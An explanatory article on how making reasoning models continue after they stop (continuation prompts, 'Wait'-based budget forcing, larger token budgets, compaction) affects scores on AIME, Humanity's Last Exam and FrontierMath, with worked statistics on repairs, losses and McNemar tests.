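# How prompting a model to continue after it stops reasoning changes scores on hard reasoning benchmarks

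## How a model stops reasoning and how it is made to continue

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one, a digit or a bracket. Many of the strongest models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, often at great length. A reasoning model is one trained to do this. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024 by scoring higher the longer it reasoned.

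How long a model reasons about a question depends on both the model and the tester. The model may stop after one page of reasoning or after several hundred. The tester sets limits and may also make the model continue after it first stops, either by sending it a message to keep going or by altering its output so that the reasoning does not end. This sometimes raises scores on hard tests, but scores can also stay the same or fall. One model may gain much more than another, so a comparison between two models can depend on how hard each was pushed to continue.

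### One question, from prompt to mark

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* includes the full prompt. The prompt first allows the model to think out loud, run Python code, and submit an answer with a tool named submit_answer. It then gives the length limits and the scoring rule, which awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. It also advises the model to make a plan, summarise its findings now and then, and check the answer against the problem before submitting. The problem comes at the end of the prompt.

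On a problem whose answer is a whole number, the model starts with a chain of thought and reasons until it needs a calculation. It then writes a special token, the end-of-thinking marker, which closes the reasoning, followed by a few lines of Python. A language model cannot run code by itself, so a surrounding program, the scaffold, runs the code and sends back whatever it printed. The scaffold also passes the prompt to the model and keeps the record. Everything the model writes between two incoming messages is one turn. After receiving the result, the model begins another turn, in which it reasons again, closes its reasoning again and may request another calculation. Eventually it makes its submission by calling submit_answer with a short Python function that returns its number. The scaffold runs the function, allowing it 30 seconds, and the model gets a point if the number is correct. The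 whole run, from first prompt to final stop, is a trajectory.

A model can stop reasoning many times in one trajectory without giving an answer. On simpler tests, it stops reasoning and answers at nearly the same point. In the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, each model finishes reasoning and then gives a single answer per question, which a second model grades.

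The scaffold can affect a model's score as much as the choice of model does. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the test owner's standard scaffold. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's own scaffold, which changes two settings.

### Why a run ends, and what gets it going again

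A model may end its reasoning on its own by producing an end-of-thinking marker. A tester who controls the output token by token can prevent this by suppressing the marker. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a program that replaces the marker with the word "Wait", so the model continues from a chain of thought that reads as if it had second thoughts. In their example, the model, s1-32B, answers a simple question about how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, counts two and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts three, and writes that its first answer came from reading too quickly.

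Making a model continue reasoning is called budget forcing, a term that also covers ending its reasoning early. To cut it short, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to give the best answer it has. On a competition test of 30 problems, lengthening the reasoning raised s1-32B's score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can use budget forcing, but outsiders who test the leading commercial models mostly cannot, because they send a message to a company's server and get finished text back. They can often request longer or shorter reasoning through a reasoning-effort setting, but they cannot delete the last token of a particular chain of thought.

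Often the model closes its reasoning and then submits an answer, ends its turn with a partial result, or says that it cannot solve the problem. The tester can then send a continuation prompt, which is any message that asks the model to keep working, even just "Continue". Anyone with a chat window can do this. In an automated test, though, the scaffold has to keep the conversation open. If it treats a submission as final, the tester must change that rule before sending a continuation prompt.

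How readily a model gives up varies between models and probably depends partly on the scoring rule. FrontierMath does not penalise wrong answers, so a model gains nothing by leaving a question blank. Tests that do penalise them give a model a reason to decline. On one such test, the factual-recall benchmark AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 72.6% of the questions it failed to get right and Claude Fable 5 attempted 63.6%; they declined the rest. Two closely related models can therefore differ by nine points in how often they attempt such questions, but this is weak evidence about giving up on a proof, because more reasoning does not usually supply a missing fact.

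Some runs end because they reach a token budget, a maximum number of turns, a time limit, or the end of the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. In FrontierMath, the scaffold forces the model to use its next message to submit an answer at 660,000 tokens, and ends the conversation at 1,000,000 whether or not the model has submitted anything. The prompt and tool outputs count toward this budget along with the reasoning. Forced submissions are hard to interpret because a wrong one looks like any other wrong answer in the results table, even though the model had not finished or chosen to stop.

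One way to keep a token limit from cutting a model off is to raise the limit. Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold in November 2025 after more and more runs had exceeded the old one, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But a larger budget doesn't help once the text has filled the context window. The scaffold can then use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the trajectory with a summary to make room for more. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a scaffold for unsolved problems that allows a million tokens of output and compacts as necessary. Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to three million tokens in total, with compaction every 50,000 tokens, according to the settings reproduced on a web page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*.

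Compaction loses information, and OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can drop the details of why an earlier fix failed. In mathematics, a model could similarly spend its second hundred thousand tokens on an approach it had already found to be hopeless. As an alternative, OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. A tester can do a cruder version of this by opening a new conversation and pasting in the notes from the old one.

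Each of these remedies works only for the kind of stop it addresses. Raising the token budget to ten million does not help a model that submits its answer after 40,000 tokens, and a message saying "keep going" cannot reach a model whose conversation the scaffold has already closed. Some runs also stop because of technical failures. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, 8 of the 48 runs hit network errors or timeouts and went directly to scoring, where most such runs count as wrong. Runs like these need to be repeated. A researcher who thought the model had given up, and then prompted it to continue over a better connection, would credit the prompt for gains that came from the connection.

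### What a single message changes

Suppose a model submits 12 when the right answer is 18, and the tester replies, "That is wrong, but you can solve this. Try again." The model reasons for another 200,000 tokens and submits 18. The reply made the model reason for longer, allowed it a second submission, and revealed that 12 was wrong. Any one of these could explain the better result without the encouragement.

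A second submission can raise a model's score even if the model guesses blindly. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. If the model is told when its first guess is wrong and can choose again, it finds the answer within two guesses two times in five. When the answer is a whole number up to 999, a second blind guess adds almost nothing. Repeated attempts also raise the scores of competent models. On SRE-Bench, a test of reconstructing how software works without its source code, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%.

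Attempts at a problem can be independent of one another, which is called parallel sampling, or each can build on the last. Muennighoff and colleagues distinguish the two by whether later computation depends on earlier computation. With a continuation prompt it does, because the model sees its earlier work and can either build on it or fail to move past it.

The hardest part of a follow-up message to keep constant is what it implies about the task. "Are you sure?" hints at a mistake, and even a bare "Continue" suggests that somebody thinks the work is unfinished. An assurance that the problem can be solved may or may not give the model real information, depending on the problem. Every question in the ordinary FrontierMath set has a known answer, so the assurance adds little there. Epoch AI also has a separate collection of unsolved problems, and it guesses that at least 10% of them, and probably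 less than 40%, have no solution that a model could find and a computer could check. No mathematician knows whether a given problem in that collection is solvable, so telling a model that it is would give the model new information.

Budget forcing and raising the token limit can also change more than the amount of computation. Budget forcing removes the extra chance by leaving the model with one graded answer, but it adds the word "Wait", which in ordinary writing tends to come just before a correction. The FrontierMath prompt states the token limit, so a tester who raises the limit and updates the prompt also tells the model to expect a longer task.

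### The tests, and where scores stand in late 2026

Much of the evidence on continuation comes from models that newer ones have long surpassed, tested on three benchmarks whose standing has changed greatly.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for strong American high-school students. They have three hours to solve 15 problems, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Benchmarks such as *AIME 2026* combine the year's two papers into 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points. The best models now solve nearly all of them. Vals AI, another independent tester, lists a top score of 98.13% in its *AIME*, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in April 2026, and no longer runs the test on new models. The 57% that s1-32B reached was a good result for a small open model at the start of 2025.

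Humanity's Last Exam is much broader. More than 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, covering mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Some are multiple choice and the rest ask for a short answer, and each has one definite answer that a quick web search should not find. Models can still improve substantially on this exam. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with tools such as web search, according to the software company Vellum, and OpenAI reports 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools. These scores are not exactly comparable with those from Artificial Analysis, which leaves out the questions with images and uses the remaining 2,158. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

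FrontierMath is the hardest of the three. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research level. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, and a typical one would take a specialist several hours. After finding errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026, with 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

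Scores on Tier 4 rose sharply within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%. Some of the increase may be due to repairs to the benchmark, since 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems needed correction or removal, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished problems. A continuation prompt can raise a score only on problems the model would otherwise have failed, so it could add at most one problem to that model's score on this test. Epoch AI has since moved on to unsolved problems. Its *AI in math* lists a benchmark from September 2026 of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős,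 all open that August, which models must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

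## How the effect on a score is calculated

A tester usually sends the same continuation prompt after every answer, because prompting only after wrong answers would reveal which ones were wrong. Continuation can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one (a repair) or a right answer into a wrong one (a loss). The change in score depends on the number of repairs and losses, and on which of the model's answers the tester counts.

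### Repairs, losses and the choice of answer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The tester then asks it to continue on all of them, and it answers each one again. 12 answers change from wrong to right (repairs), and 8 change from right to wrong (losses).

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| First answer wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
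| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The first-answer score is 40. The last-answer score, which counts only the second answer, is 44. The any-answer score, which gives credit if either answer is right, is 52. With N questions, a repairs and b losses, the last-answer score differs from the first-answer score by (a − b)/N, and the any-answer score is higher than the first-answer score by a/N.

Since a/N cannot be negative, an any-answer score cannot show harm. If the prompt had produced the same 12 repairs but made all 40 right answers wrong, the any-answer score would still be 52, while the last-answer score would be 12. With three or more answers per question, the any-answer score also counts a right answer that the model reached midway and then abandoned. Counting such answers is reasonable if the user can check them, as with a computer-checked proof. A user who has to act on the model's final answer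 needs the last-answer score.

Researchers often turn the two counts into rates, as in *S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to correct themselves. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the loss rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong. In the example both are 20% (12 of 60 and 8 of 40), and the score rises only because the model had more wrong answers than right ones. A model that started with 70 right answers and had the same rates would make 6 repairs and 14 losses, so its score would fall to 62. The same rates can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's. In general, if p is the first-answer score, r the repair rate and l the loss rate, the last-answer score changes by r(1 − p) − lp.

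In practice, the net change can easily be negative. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers. They improved 233 answers and worsened 342, for a net fall of 2.1%. The fall was largest on easy questions (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%), as expected, since models have more correct answers to lose on easy questions. In about 70% of the losses, the model had identified a nonexistent error in its original answer.

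The effect on a score also depends on the tester's rule for accepting revisions. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues had models translate word problems into code for a solver. When a model reviewed and rewrote its own code, it broke 11.8% of the correct versions. This fell to 1.3% when the researchers replaced the self-review with automatic checks and kept a rewrite only if those checks found fewer errors than before.

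### Whether 12 against 8 could be chance

The usual tool here is the exact McNemar test. It ignores the 80 questions whose mark stayed the same and looks only at the 20 that changed. If a change were equally likely to be a repair or a loss, the 20 changes would behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin. The test asks how often the coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8:

p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,8)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.50

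Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 20 tosses. A split at least this uneven would turn up about half the time by chance, so the four-point gain is no evidence that the prompt helps. With only 20 changes, it doesn't show that the prompt is useless either. The split would have had to be at least 15 to 5 for p to fall below the customary 0.05. On a test ten times as large, the same proportions, 120 repairs and 80 losses, would give a p below 0.01.

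Suppose the model learns nothing from its first attempt and solves each question afresh, like a second coin toss. If its chance of success on a question is p each time, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one. Gains and losses therefore balance on average. Many answers change and the any-answer score rises, but the last-answer score stays the same on average. Examples of wrong answers becoming right are therefore not enough to show that the model corrected its mistakes.

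For the same reason, the test is meaningless on any-answer scores. It would compare 12 gains with zero losses and give a p-value of 0.0005, but the scoring rule makes losses impossible whatever the model does.

The exact test is also conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, tried it in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. Its false alarm rate averaged about 2%, below the 5% limit, which means it misses more real effects. They recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For 12 against 8, this gives a p-value of 0.38, which doesn't change the conclusion.

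A tester can compare two messages in the same way, by counting the questions on which only one of them produced a change. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answers, used this method for several types of pushback. For one model, two types had overall rates of changed answers less than one percentage point apart, yet the paired comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.30. For example, if 3 of 1,000 answers changed only with one message and 10 changed only with the other, the ratio would be 0.30 and the difference 0.7 points. The raw counts should appear beside the ratio because it is based on only 13 questions in this example.

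### When there was no first answer

Some of the 60 questions without a right first answer may have had no answer because the run hit its token budget. Suppose that 15 were blank and 45 were wrong, and that 9 of the 12 gains came from the blanks. The model then corrected only three wrong answers and changed eight right answers to wrong ones. Among the questions it had already answered, continuation reduced the number right from 40 to 35, although the total score rose from 40 to 44.

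The nine recovered answers mainly show that the original budget was too small. A larger one might have produced them without a prompt to continue. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025), an early re-evaluation of reasoning models, found that replies close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.

A careful record lists each answer as right, wrong or missing, both before and after the prompt. This includes cases where a right answer goes missing, which can happen if the scaffold discards the first submission when the model resumes and the budget then runs out. On tests that penalise wrong answers, a missing answer that becomes wrong also lowers the score.

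### Correctness feedback and guessing

Correctness feedback means telling the model whether the answer it has just submitted is right. Normally the run stops at the first right answer, so the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the last-answer score equals the any-answer score. Telling the model that an answer is wrong also rules out that option.

A model that guesses at random among five options is right 20% of the time. If it makes three different guesses and any correct guess counts, it succeeds 60% of the time. If only the third guess counts and the model gets no feedback on the first two, the rate is still 20%. Three independent runs may repeat a guess, so at least one of them is right 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%, of the time.

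Guessing of this kind can account for most of a published gain. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) let older models revise their answers up to twice, and used the answer key to stop each run once the answer was right. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Two blind guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of the 24.2% it had missed, raising its score to 87.9%. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% after one round of revision and scored 41.8% after two. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5% with the key, less than the 91% expected from blind guessing, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

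Blind guessing gains almost nothing on questions with open answers, but feedback still helps a model that has narrowed the answer to three candidates and cannot choose between them. A tester has to decide whether to count that as solving the problem. Counting it seems fair when the user would have a checker anyway, such as a program's test suite.

### The curve of success against tokens

A score at one token budget doesn't show what the score would be at a larger one, so testers can plot the share of runs that have succeeded against the number of tokens used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, defines this curve for tests with right and wrong answers. Each run counts as 0 until its first right submission and as 1 from then on. S(t) is the average over all runs when each has used up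 to t tokens. If S(1 million) is 0.40 and S(10 million) is 0.52, then 12% of all runs first reached a right answer between those two budgets.

S(t) counts a problem as solved if any answer the model has given by time t is correct, so the curve can never fall. A curve that scored only the latest answer could rise and then fall as the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones, even while S(t) stayed flat.

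A plateau may mean that the remaining problems are too hard for the model, or that the runs had already ended. A run that stops after 200,000 tokens contributes a flat line all the way to 10 million, even though it never used the remaining tokens. McFadyen and colleagues end a run when a second model judges three submissions in a row to be equivalent, and turn limits and timeouts in other scaffolds have a similar effect. Poor compaction can also flatten a curve. Because a plateau describes the model under only one elicitation protocol, it cannot show that different tools or several fresh attempts would also fail. The tester therefore needs to publish how the runs ended along with the curve.

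Whether a curve counts as flat also depends on the total number of runs. These curves normally have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the tokens by the same factor. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget and call growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 100 problems and five runs of each, one extra success in that doubling adds 0.2 points, a slope of about 0.7, so the curve counts as flat. With only 12 problems, as they had for FrontierMath, one extra success adds 1.7 points, a slope of about 5.5, and the curve counts as still rising.

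### Isolating the cause

Comparing the answers before and after the prompt within the same trajectory removes one source of luck, because both scores share a first attempt. With separate runs with and without the prompt, a lucky set of first attempts in either run could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. The before-and-after difference still combines the effects of more computation, another chance to answer and the wording of the message.

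To test the effect of encouragement, the tester can save each trajectory when the model answers and make two copies. One copy receives "Continue working on this problem." The other receives the same sentence preceded by "You can solve this." Both have the same remaining budget and number of submissions, and neither is told whether its answer is correct. Any difference in their last-answer scores is then due to the encouragement or to chance. Encouragement might work by making the model reason for longer, so the tester should also record how many tokens each copy used, or compare the copies after they have used the same number.

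The message must not contain anything useful that the original prompt lacked. Huang and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Asking the model to look for missing concepts and revise had raised the share of concepts used from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the original prompt did not clearly say that all the concepts were required. When the researchers added this requirement to the original prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of the concepts, and revising lowered the share to 75.1%.

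To find out whether continuing is a good use of computation, the tester needs to compare it with parallel sampling at equal total tokens. For example, a run that uses 200,000 tokens before the prompt to continue and 200,000 after it should be compared with two independent runs of 200,000 tokens each. Both methods need the same scoring rule. Crediting the parallel runs for any right answer among them, but the continued run only for its last answer, would unfairly favor the parallel runs.

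Comparing methods that use the same number of responses can reverse a conclusion. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83.0% using nine responses per question, compared with 76.7% for a single response, but taking the most common answer among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Methods that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote among eight independent solutions with a vote among eight solutions that the model had refined over four rounds. For one small model, the refined solutions scored 32.5% on a 40-question mathematics contest, against 17.5% for the plain vote. But each round of refinement has three steps, so the method calls the model 104 times per question, compared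 with eight for the plain vote. The paper reports total computation separately, including the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Counting input tokens matters for continuation because a long trajectory has to go back in as input every time the model resumes.

Comparison with a fresh start can also show whether the earlier work helped. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) studied pairs of models in which one reviews the other's answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3%, and Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when reviewing its answers. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% from the question alone, and 90.4% with a review prompt and an empty placeholder in place of the draft, so the improvement over GPT-4o-mini's score is not evidence that the drafts helped. On programming problems, the reviewing model scored significantly higher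 with the placeholder than with the weaker model's real draft. For a continuation prompt, the equivalent control is a new conversation with the same budget and none of the earlier work.

### Better reasoning or a different stopping point

Even with these controls, comparing finished answers can confuse longer reasoning with better reasoning, because a model may stop at different points under different prompts or settings. An encouraging message, for example, might raise the score by making runs longer, without improving the reasoning at any given length.

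In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated the two by comparing paired runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they ended its reasoning and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. They used GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test.

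Researchers let OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish a run at low or medium reasoning effort, then cut off a high-effort run at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Most of this advantage came from having already finished rather than from more efficient reasoning. When the researchers compared every pair at a fixed 512 tokens, pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the gap, while pairs in which both runs were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points. High effort could be more accurate when it was allowed to run to the end.

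An instruction can also change the reasoning itself. Qwen3-14B, another open model, scored 59.7% on the MMLU-Pro questions when cut off at 512 tokens. An instruction to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised this to 63.5%. Even in pairs of runs where neither had finished, the model was 2.7 points more accurate with the instruction. With a cutoff of 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was one point and could have been due to chance.

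A smaller analysis in the same paper looked at Qwen runs with a wrong early answer. The model corrected 20.0% to 30.1% of them when it had to answer immediately, and 26.5% to 38.2% when it could first reason at length. Attributing every correction after the long continuation to the extra reasoning would therefore overstate its effect, since many of those corrections didn't need it. In 35.8% to 55.8% of the continuations, the model kept its original wrong answer.

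Comparing long runs with short ones can't replace this method, because hard questions lead to both long replies and wrong ones. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's GPQA runs were still going, and those tend to be on the questions it found hardest. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer replies were more often wrong, even when the model had finished them, but that doesn't show that further reasoning makes answers worse.

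### Small tests, random seeds and hardware

A language model normally chooses its tokens partly at random, so its score can change each time it is run on the same test. A number called the random seed fixes those choices. Early results on reasoning models often came from one seed and a test of only 30 questions, where a gain can amount to one or two more correct answers, as it did with budget forcing in s1.

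In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the noise by running nine small open models with 20 seeds each. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, and varied most on the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and a contest with 40 questions. The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. On the same hardware, two common testing programs gave one model scores of 22.2% and 17.7%, but gave another model identical scores. When the researchers re-tested several published training methods under uniform conditions, many of the reported improvements fell within this noise.

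They recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds. If the score from a single run typically differs from the long-run average by 5 points, the mean of ten runs typically differs from it by about 1.6. But more seeds can't make up for having only 30 questions, because the model might score higher or lower on another 30 of similar difficulty.

For a continuation experiment, this means taking several first attempts at each question and sending the prompt several times from each saved trajectory, all on the same hardware. The repeats do not count as extra questions, because ten continuations of one problem tend to succeed or fail together. Entering them in a McNemar test as ten separate pairs would make p far too small. Carlon and colleagues avoid this by averaging the repeats within each question, then estimating the uncertainty from the spread between questions.

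## Experiments on open models: extending the reasoning itself

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can decide at any token whether its chain of thought continues or ends. They can also save a partial chain of thought and continue it in several ways, so that everything before the intervention is identical. Most of these experiments use small open models and school or competition mathematics problems.

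### Budget forcing in s1

In January 2025 several groups were trying to reproduce the way o1's scores rose with longer reasoning, since OpenAI had not published its method. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest approach that would work. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that had no training in long reasoning, and collected 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics. A Google reasoning model wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each. The researchers removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

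This training accounts for most of the improvement. The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and the trained model, s1-32B, solved 15. The researchers then applied budget forcing, replacing the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" a set number of times before letting the model answer. The model solved 16 problems with two continuations and 17 with more, which is the 57% reported in the paper's abstract. By six continuations the score had leveled off, at an average of about 7,300 reasoning tokens per problem.

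The gain of two problems is weak evidence on its own. Even if it came from two repairs and no losses, two changes would go in the same direction half the time if repairs and losses were equally likely. The researchers also ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, so the score comes from a single run rather than an average over many.

On the paper's other two tests, which are larger, budget forcing helped s1-32B correctly answer six more of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and two more of the 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty in MATH500. Some of these gains came from ending the reasoning, which budget forcing does as well as extending it. A cap of about 30,000 tokens, without any "Wait", produced two of the six extra answers on GPQA Diamond and both of those on MATH500. The cap helped because the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, and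 the program then made it give its best guess.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared several ways of making the model continue twice:

| What replaced the end-of-thinking marker | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (model allowed to stop) | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| No word, marker suppressed | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
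| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The second row is the paper's closest test of more computation with no added words. The model had to keep writing, but it solved no additional AIME problems and got 14 fewer questions right on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA Diamond. A model that was about to finish may have little to add unless something directs it back to its working. All three words led to better scores on GPQA Diamond than adding no word, so the content of the insertion seems to matter. The table can't show which word is best, because "Wait" beats "Hmm" by only one AIME problem.

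Suppressing the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops, and the context window also limits how long the reasoning can run. The paper argues that extending one chain of thought works better than parallel sampling, since a majority vote among 64 answers from the original Qwen model scored below s1-32B. But s1-32B had extra training that the original model lacked, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

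### How much of the curve comes from cutting reasoning short

The best-known figure in the s1 paper shows accuracy rising with reasoning length, but the points towards the left come from cutting the model off before it had finished. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that the model improves the longer it is made to think. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the effects of cutting reasoning short and extending it, using s1-32B and four other models on AIME 2024.

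To test the effect of cutting reasoning short, Wu set a maximum length that each model rarely exceeded, then halved it repeatedly. Accuracy fell in every model that stayed within the limit, including two Qwen models with no training on long chains of thought. Wu excluded a fifth model because it kept reasoning whatever the instruction. Models that write short solutions began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1-32B could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its original output, probably because long chains of thought often solve a problem more than once. Accuracy approaches zero as the limit becomes very short, so any model that needs to write out its working will produce a curve that rises to its ordinary score. In s1, the part of the curve up to 50% came from cutting reasoning short, and only the last two problems came from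 extending it.

Wu tracked s1-32B's answers through seven successive "Wait"s. Accuracy was fairly steady through the first three, rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth. Some answers changed even while accuracy was steady. After one "Wait" the model solved one problem and missed another, and after two it did the reverse. Most other answers never changed.

For the remaining four models, Wu used a commercial interface, let each model finish its response, then added "Wait" and sent the whole conversation back. This is closer to a continuation prompt than to budget forcing, because the model had already answered. Each model answered the 30 problems three times, although Wu discarded one nonsensical run of DeepSeek-V3. After two "Wait"s, the four models gained three, two, one and zero correct answers, a total of six out of 330.

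| Model | First answer right | Right after two "Wait"s | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The strongest of the four, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, rarely changed its answer. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote something like "let's re-check this" and then repeated its solution. In 86.7% of cases, its response to the second "Wait" was identical to its response to the first. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, nearly eliminated the exact repetition but lowered first-answer scores, from 28.3% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.3% to zero for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

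Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy rose as its chains of thought grew longer during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. That model learned to use more reasoning and then stopped on its own. Imposing limits on one finished model produces a similar curve, but that curve doesn't show whether the model would benefit from continuing past its own stopping point. Wu's data suggest that continuing gives a small average gain, correcting some answers and spoiling others, and that nobody can tell the two apart without the answer key.

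### Other models, other words and a learned token

s1 was one model with one training recipe, so its result might not carry over. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a replication published with the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tried budget forcing on different model families, on models without reasoning training and with keywords other than "Wait". They found settings in which it helped and others in which it did not.

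*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025) tests whether a word chosen by people is the best thing to insert, and its figures show how much the benefit varies. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary, started it with the embedding of "Wait", and trained only that embedding by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions. During testing, the program inserted the new token wherever the model would have ended its reasoning.

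On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the paper's main comparison is a gain of 4.2 points for the learned token against 1.3 for a fixed word. With up to three forced continuations the gains were larger, and they differed greatly between the three small models, all of which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1:

| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
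| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B have nearly the same baseline score on GSM8K, but "Wait" raises one by two points and the other by more than six. On AIME 2025, neither "Wait" nor the learned token changed any model's score by more than a point. Each AIME score averages 64 answers per problem, which removes most of the sampling noise, but 30 problems is still a small set.

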